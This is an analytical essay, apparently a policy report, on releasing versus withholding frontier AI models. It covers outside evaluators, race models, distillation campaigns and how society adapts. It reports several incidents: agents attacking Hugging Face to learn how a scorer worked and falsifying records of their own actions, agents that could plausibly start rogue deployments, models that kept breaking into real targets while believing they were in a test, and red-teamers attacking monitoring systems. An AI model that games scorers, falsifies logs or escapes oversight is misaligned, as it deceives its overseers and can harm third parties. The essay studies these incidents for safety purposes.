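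OpenAI's disclosure about a model that nobody outside the company could use helped Anthropic find three incidents. Anthropic began its review two days after the announcement and had identified all three by the following day, although the first had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Outsiders may still know about only a small part of what happens in internal tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. That number is an allegation in a lawsuit, but if it is roughly right, the public has heard about very few of these incidents.

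### What selected outsiders can find

A company can also let a few outsiders test its models without releasing them. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, non-public versions of its models, some with protections removed, so that the institute could test the safeguards against biological misuse. The institute met weekly with the company and produced more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which OpenAI fixed by retraining its models.

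The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws. CAISI then combined them with a trick that misled the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product but did some of this testing after its release, when hostile users could have found the same flaws and not reported them.

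Outsiders with access to internal records can investigate things customers cannot see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the agents they used internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which AI runs without its developer's permission, but could not yet make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR identified the general danger while the models were still hidden from the public, though it did not predict the Hugging Face attack.

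Confidential evidence also helps outsiders judge a company's claims about itself. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using unpublished material and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. Public users could not have done this because they have no access to that system.

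METR and Redwood staff had also investigated the Hugging Face attack in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them, and received more than a thousand complete records of what the agents had done. They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not remove the main motive for another attack.

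The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though Wijk and colleagues wrote that the account notes any important removal. The three investigators had far more material than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt described as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR thinks a full investigation, which would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the planned remedies would work, could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

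Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with employee-like access, would have more time. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wants them to test finished models and also to examine how a company trains its models and whether it keeps its safety promises. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received this access on 15 October. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of the models' design.

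OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access in September, but the agreements the company signed with four organisations on 16 November are narrower. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research has four months to look for signs that models secretly work against the company. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

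In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

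The Hugging Face case suggests Von Arx's objection is important. One team at OpenAI knew something in May that the people responding to an incident in July did not. An evaluator who could read staff messages and talk to anyone might have linked that knowledge to the incident, but one who received a set of models and a list of approved colleagues probably would not have.

An evaluator's independence depends on its financial ties as well as its access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and that the two companies already ran a joint business. An evaluator that hopes to keep a company as a partner has a reason to soften bad news.

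The table compares what each group is best placed to find.

| Who is looking | What they are well placed to find | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public users | Unexpected uses, very rare faults and effects on ordinary life | How the model behaves without safeguards or inside the company's systems |
| The developer, watching its live service | Real attackers and how they disguise their requests | Misuse of models that run on other people's computers |
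| Government testers | Dangerous abilities and holes in safeguards, sometimes before release | Uses that nobody thought to test |
| Embedded evaluators | Faults in training and monitoring, broken promises and ignored warnings | Effects that appear only among millions of users, and anything outside their agreed scope |

Testing by selected outsiders can therefore reveal much of what public use would about security and misalignment, but very little about how people live with AI.

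### Whether the lessons carry over to stronger models

OpenAI could correct GPT-4o quickly because anyone could see the flattery and the model didn't resist the correction. The case for learning through release depends on each model resembling the last, and a stronger model might hide its faults. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception from them, developers could have learned a great deal about flattery and misuse from years of public use and still be unprepared for a model that deceives them. They can study a fault only once models are capable of it, and it may become dangerous only a few model generations later.

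Testing has a similar weakness, since a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In the recent Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, because they believed the automatic scorer would read it. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified small parts. These agents knew they were being scored, so the figures do not measure how often a model recognises a test that its developers have tried to disguise.

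Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for part of a test. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet connection was real. It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. A newer research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, but it had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

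Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, if it takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real, or better than it is, if it behaves well because it thinks someone is checking. A developer who knows only that the model recognised the test cannot tell which has happened.

Public use avoids part of this problem because the tasks are real, but those tasks seldom give a model the chance to show its most harmful behaviour. For example, a model that would sabotage its successor's training cannot do so while planning a user's holiday. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic said simulations of high-stakes situations were likely to catch behaviour that ordinary testing with real users would not.

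Lessons about how a company handles warnings may carry over better than lessons about a particular model. Somebody inside OpenAI had noticed a problem before both the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acted within days of releasing the GPT-4o update, once it saw how the model behaved in use. Internal Model 1 had no customers to complain, and the first outsider to notice was the victim of the attack. Release can thus pressure a company to act on what its staff already suspect, which the evaluators have little power to do. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches based on such suspicions, even when the measurements looked good, but that promise did not cover Internal Model 1, which it never planned to launch.

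## Whether release speeds up rivals and spreads dangerous abilities

A company's rivals also learn from its releases. They can see what has become possible and train their own models on the new model's answers. Bostrom's worry that the leader's margin would shrink was mainly about shared code and research. With a hosted model, the danger depends on how rivals react to news of one another's progress and on how much ability they gain from a release.

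### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such reactions, which the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the winner's precautions alone decide whether it causes a disaster. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
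- µ is the highest possible capability. When it is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.
- s is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is c − s, so any added precaution slows it by an equal amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team chooses the level of precaution that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

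The winner's precautions, which can never exceed 1, depend on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, s = c/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, s = Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's margin over the second team.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. The table applies the formulas to a close race and an uneven one.

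| Capabilities | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |

In the close race, the second team considers defeat as bad as disaster, so it drops all its precautions and scores 1.4. The leader can then take only 0.2 of precaution if it wants to stay ahead. In the uneven race, the leader knows it can't be overtaken and takes every precaution. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams' capabilities are public. The chance is zero when neither team knows either capability, but real companies have some idea of their own abilities.

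Public information can make the race less dangerous. If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. When capabilities are public, more competitors make the race more dangerous. In the original example, having five teams instead of two would raise the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. If a release draws new companies into the race, their entry may affect the danger more than what existing companies learn from the release.

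Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. They let luck play a part, so that the chance of team 1 beating team 2 is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, k is a team's score, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With an infinite m, the team with the higher score always wins, as before. With a small m, cutting corners gains a team little, so a leader who sees a rival close behind has less reason to cut them.

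Public information is then riskier than private information only when small leads are very decisive. In one high-enmity case plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the two are equally risky when m is 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. If leads are less decisive than that, openness about capabilities is safer. In another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak competitor tends not to use a risky technology unless it catches up.

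Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles fast. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, the first satellite, was a real and public Soviet success in a close race, and it also made the Americans hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't test it, and the United States had other reasons to want missiles.

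The missile case is still a useful warning about partial secrecy. When anonymous employees describe extraordinary unreleased models and their company publishes no measurements, rivals may overestimate its lead. Publishing test results could calm rivals if the lead is small and hard to turn into victory, or if it is too large to close, but could alarm them if the race is close and the first to finish wins everything.

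It is unclear whether AI is that decisive. The leading companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, which suggests that a few months' lead has not won anything permanent. That could change if AI starts to improve itself so quickly that a small lead grows on its own. Neither model is enough to settle whether to release, because both cover how rivals respond to news but keep each team's capability fixed. A release can make rivals more capable.

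### What happened after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April, Google merged its two main AI research groups. The order of events fits Mowshowitz's description of ChatGPT as a starting gun, and the advertisement's mistake suggests that Google was in a hurry.

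However, nobody can know how 2023 would have gone without ChatGPT. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, so it already had much of the technology. Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI already had GPT-4 internally when it launched ChatGPT, and GPT-4's release in March 2023 might have set off the same reaction a few months later. Anthropic had finished training its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and held it back for safety research, but that did not stop OpenAI from launching a chatbot. At most, ChatGPT's release brought the rush forward, and the sequence of events doesn't show by how much.

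Before ChatGPT came out, developers could already use models of similar ability through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT mainly showed rivals and investors that the public wanted such a product. A popular consumer app may therefore speed up competition more than a quiet release to businesses, even if both use the same model. The effect is also hard to repeat, since companies already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI are convinced that it matters. Kokotajlo goes further and thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can.

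### How quickly others catch up

Secrecy could keep a leading model's abilities scarce only until other developers match them. Most estimates of how long that takes compare the best hosted models with the best open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese companies.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, across many tests | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
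| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It combined many test results into one index and, for each day, found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher than the leading model's. Epoch's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

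The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would help reconcile Epoch's figure with the eight months that CAISI (2026) found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch also can't include unreleased models, so its figure leaves out the gap between companies' internal and public models.

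The best evidence on dangerous abilities concerns hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of two Chinese models. One of them, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

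AISI warns against inferring other abilities from these results. A model that writes good attack code might be much further behind in biology, or less far behind. AISI also declines to predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a later model, but it uses a different measure, so the gap has not necessarily widened since July.

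These lags don't show how much release helps rivals catch up. If a Chinese company matches an American model six months after its launch, it may have copied something or may have been six months behind all along. A lag can also shrink because the leader made little progress. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, appeared only four months after OpenAI previewed its own, o1. Explaining this difference requires looking at how ability passes from one developer to another.

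### How ability spreads

A developer can keep its methods secret while selling the model, as most leading companies now do. Methods still spread, because researchers change jobs, talk to one another and reconstruct what they can. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. But a company that learns a new method must still train a model with it, which may take three months, while the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying methods has evidently not removed their need for trial and error.

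Knowing that an approach works can also help a rival decide to try it. After o1 appeared, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. OpenAI had also given hints about its method, so it is hard to tell how much this knowledge helped by itself. To keep rivals from learning that a model works, a company would have to hide the model's existence and test results as well as the model itself, and would lose the benefits of disclosure.

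Hosted release can help rivals most directly through distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

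| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools and operating computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is unusually direct evidence that a rival can start using a release almost immediately.

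The campaigns then grew. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July. Alibaba's operators allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to every request, then used the results to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns in September. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked the core of that activity to people at Moonshot.

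These accounts come from the companies' own records or their government, and Anthropic competes with the accused developers and supports restrictions on selling them chips. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that nobody has independently published server logs or training data to prove the most recent claims. Several companies and agencies describe similar conduct, so it probably happened on a large scale, but the volume of traffic is a poor measure of how much the developers gained.

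Epoch AI cautiously estimates that distillation can make computing power go several times further, which would help greatly but probably not overcome a tenfold shortage. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. How much ability a student model gains also depends on its size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while models trained on its answers scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, likewise concludes that distillation can transfer selected skills but not a leading model's full ability.

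Keeping a model internal stops rivals from distilling it, but a company can also make distillation harder while keeping the model available. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, found its defences too hard to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data taken from its models by around 90% to 99%. The Chinese developers then reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had looser protections, so one company's caution may only send distillers to another company's models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that rivals can buy other customers' conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct collection.

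Thieves can steal a company's model weights and research whether or not the model is public, because both are on the company's computers. In January 2026, according to the US Justice Department, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for the benefit of China. The documents described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, and Google had never published this information. The case doesn't show that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights, which would give the thief the whole model at once. Keeping a model internal may reduce the number of computers that hold a copy, but it also makes the model more worth stealing. Older technologies leaked too, including machines that Britain had banned from export.

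Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities most completely, and the model's refusals do little to limit its use. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks but usually complied when asked again. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, at about $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases. A company that releases only a hosted version doesn't spread its model this way, so this danger is an argument against publishing weights but a much weaker one for secrecy.

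Even if Claude is released only as a hosted model, another developer can train on its answers and publish the resulting model's weights. Some of Claude's skills may then end up in a file that nobody can recall. The campaigns Anthropic described focused on coding and using software tools, which are also useful for hacking. But nobody has shown how much of GLM-5.3's ability to attack Firefox came from American models.

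### What nobody has measured

Keeping a model internal closes some of these channels and leaves others open.

| How ability spreads | Does keeping the model internal stop it? | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Only if the company also withholds its research | How much rivals learn from papers, and how much from former staff |
| Knowing that something works | Only if the company also hides what the model can do | How much sooner rivals succeed because they know |
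| Training on outputs | Yes, for that model | How much of a rival's progress comes from it |
| Theft | No | How often it happens without anyone noticing |
| Published weights | Yes, and so does hosted release | How much harm people do with downloaded models that they could not do otherwise |

Developers and researchers could gather some of the missing evidence about training on a rival's outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI could let independent investigators examine their logs and compare the outputs each rival took with the abilities of its next model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures so far do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry as a whole. Researchers could also train two otherwise identical models, one with a rival's answers and one without, and test both for dangerous skills as well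 as school mathematics.

Mythos Preview is a rougher test case. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but released a comparable model, Fable 5, to the public only on 9 June. If news of Mythos Preview was enough to help rivals, Epoch's four-month average would put an equally capable open-weight model in early August. If rivals needed to train on a public model's answers, it would arrive closer to early October. But the comparison is flawed because rivals could have trained on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before Fable 5 came out. GPT-5.5 went on sale on 23 April, and AISI ranked it with Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability.

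## Whether society adapts between one release and the next

OpenAI argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt, but it releases new models without waiting for society to do so. Scott Alexander raised this objection in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He wrote that a company that wanted society to adjust step by step would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought nobody believed society had even partly adapted to any of them.

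He guessed at three reasons a company might hurry. It might want to build a lead while models are harmless, then use that lead to work on safety once models are dangerous enough to be worth studying. It might want to use up the easy improvements in algorithms early, so that later progress depends on computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. Or it might hope that a frightening but survivable accident would come years, rather than months, before the most dangerous models.

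Alexander doubted all three plans. Rivals had matched OpenAI's models within months, so it had little lead to give up, and each plan relied on companies and governments behaving responsibly later. The attack on Hugging Face is perhaps the closest event so far to the frightening accident he described. Chief executives have since called for slower progress, but no binding limit on development has followed.

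Still, Alexander's rule would be hard to follow literally. People often start adapting to a technology only when they use it. A school has little reason to rewrite its exams because of a chatbot its pupils can't get. One company also can't give society the time it needs, because rivals will keep releasing models while it waits. In the essay Alexander was criticising, OpenAI conceded part of his point, writing that developers might need to slow down together at critical moments so that society could adapt, even if they didn't need the time to solve technical safety problems.

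This is a good defence of a single company, but it does not justify the pace of the whole industry. If no company can slow down alone, that is a reason for a rule that applies to all of them.

### What counts as adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or how widely it has spread. The paper describes a chain of events in which a developer creates an ability, other people get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, this causes initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Withholding a model or filtering its answers interrupts the chain in the first two steps, while adaptation interrupts it later, in one of three ways.

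| Type of adaptation | Against emails that trick staff into giving hackers access | Against AI-made election propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly | Hide staff names and contact details | Make election interference a crime |
| Defence stops the use from doing its initial harm | Train staff, and limit who can open sensitive files | Label or remove fake videos |
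| Remedy limits the damage that follows | Plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful | Investigate, and in extreme cases rerun the election |

Under this definition, a society can adopt AI without adapting to it. For example, a bank that connects a chatbot to its customers' accounts has adopted AI quickly, but it may have made those accounts easier to steal from.

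To adapt, people have to identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues list the information that helps identify risks. Governments can receive plans for large training runs, test results and safety cases before a model's release. Only records of how people use the model and what goes wrong require the model to be in use. Sometimes a forecast is enough for people to start responding. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on hardening critical infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread.

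Knowing about a danger doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, though. Governments took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its effects were widely understood. Delay is worst when the damage is hard to undo. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of sudden mass unemployment, which could cause so much unrest that governments would find the situation harder to manage than the early stages of automation. They recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt.

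### Toner's adaptation buffer

The time a company can give society by withholding a model depends on how soon others can build a similar one. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, introduced the idea of this "adaptation buffer" in 2025. It is the period between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that period, defenders can know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do.

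Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why the buffer always runs out. The best model of the day costs more and more to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. By one estimate, training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

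Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent attempt to keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

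She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, for example by keeping the weights of new frontier models private. Researchers can forecast an ability earlier, so that defensive work begins before the ability fully exists. The extra time helps only if people use it for large projects such as educating power grid operators about AI-driven attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

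Toner acknowledges that this might not work, because several threats could arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already widely available much better at hacking. She is even less hopeful about AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Her argument supports disclosure and early access for defenders over full secrecy or immediate public release. If a company hides a new ability, the buffer may be running out while nobody outside can use it. Releasing the ability to everyone at once may let attackers get it before defenders have acted.

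### How fast the models change

Epoch AI's index of general AI ability gives a rough measure of the pace of releases. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch reports that no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median model led for about seven weeks.

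A new top-scoring model does not always give society something new to adapt to. On an index that averages many skills, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7 a month later, but the margin of error on each score spans more than nine points. Small gains still add up, and by April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.3. A modest rise in the average can also include a big jump in one skill, such as hacking.

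### How fast work and law change

Workplaces have adapted much more slowly. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports that 38% of employees told Gallup in late 2025 that their workplace had integrated AI, essentially the same share as in the previous quarter. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the uptake "surprisingly slow" given what was possible. Public release allowed firms to adopt AI, but after three years most workplaces had not integrated it.

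The effect on jobs is harder to see. In a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of firms said AI had made no difference to their productivity or employment. Such a survey can miss losses in a few occupations, or among young people whom firms never hired. It also came before the models of spring 2026. Investors reacted before most firms had noticed any effect of using AI. An index of North American software companies fell 15% in January 2026 because shareholders feared that AI would replace the companies' products.

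Legislation took longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but public use still influenced what the law covered. Negotiators later added duties for developers of general-purpose models, and ChatGPT's popularity helped make those duties a central issue. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties began to apply a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch.

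Governments can act faster when they only need to give an order, as the US government did with Fable 5. But such an order limits who can use a model and leaves society no better prepared when access is restored.

### How fast people fix software

Software security offers the clearest test of a buffer because Anthropic deliberately created one there. It gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, through Project Glasswing. Disclosure and restricted access, rather than public use, caused what followed.

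Finding software flaws proved easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of these projects, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, though that figure presumably excludes the many not yet fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

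Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, since maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that few had followed. By 2 November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and 217 fixes. In the previous two months, the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

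These figures probably make the project look worse than it was. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and VulnCheck, which sells security data, traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the fixes on the company's own list. But some of the findings were less valuable than they seemed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated six more as low severity. Vague disclosure is also of little use to defenders, and the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that the company was asking people to trust claims whose details it would not release.

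Organisations that repaired their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to the customers being able to fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. These results still show that a public model can help defenders on a large scale, and that giving a few organisations the best model achieves little if nobody pays for the repairs.

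The number of newly published flaws has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 17,004 in October 2026, four times as many as in October 2025. AI has almost certainly made flaws easier to find, though Epoch AI notes that more people may also be looking for them. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos found.

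They also mention outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, which suggested that hurried repairs were breaking things. ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'* reports research by the security company Terra, which found that the share of open-source fixes reported as faulty within 90 days rose from under 0.5% to 2.3% after March 2026. Society can therefore adapt too fast as well as too slowly, since faulty fixes can break systems and even show attackers where to look.

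A fix protects users only after they install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* gives a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and 107 days for others. These figures come from February 2026, so they describe how quickly organisations patched before Mythos.

A rough calculation shows what this means for the buffer. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models in hacking ability by about four to seven months. Suppose someone uses a frontier model to find a software flaw, the software's maintainers fix it in two weeks, and organisations then install the fix at a steady rate, with half finished after 107 days.

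| When attackers get a model that can find the flaw | Organisations still exposed |
|---|---|
| Seven months after defenders start | 28% |
| Four months after defenders start | 50% |
| One month after defenders start | 90% |

The last row could describe a company that hides its model for three months of a four-month buffer. If hiding the model also slowed rivals down, as it might, the company would waste less of the buffer. But in every row, the time people take to install repairs matters at least as much as the time the developer waits.

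So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws Anthropic found. Of the 442, VulnCheck knows of only two that anyone has exploited. Perhaps defenders fixed the others first, or most were never useful to attackers. Epoch AI points out in its analysis of Mythos that finding a weakness is a different skill from turning it into a working attack.

The table below sets these speeds beside the pace of releases.

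| What changed | Speed | What mainly drove it |
|---|---|---|
| The leading model | A new leader about every seven weeks | Competition between developers |
| Use of AI at work | 38% of employees reported it after three years of ChatGPT | Public use |
| Employment | 80% of firms reported no effect | Neither, so far |
| EU enforcement powers | Three years and eight months after ChatGPT | Partly public use, though the Commission proposed the law earlier |
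| Repair of open-source flaws | 217 recorded fixes in seven months | Restricted access and disclosure |
| Installation of repairs | A median of about three months | Disclosure of each flaw, not of the AI model |

### Is slow adoption itself the buffer?

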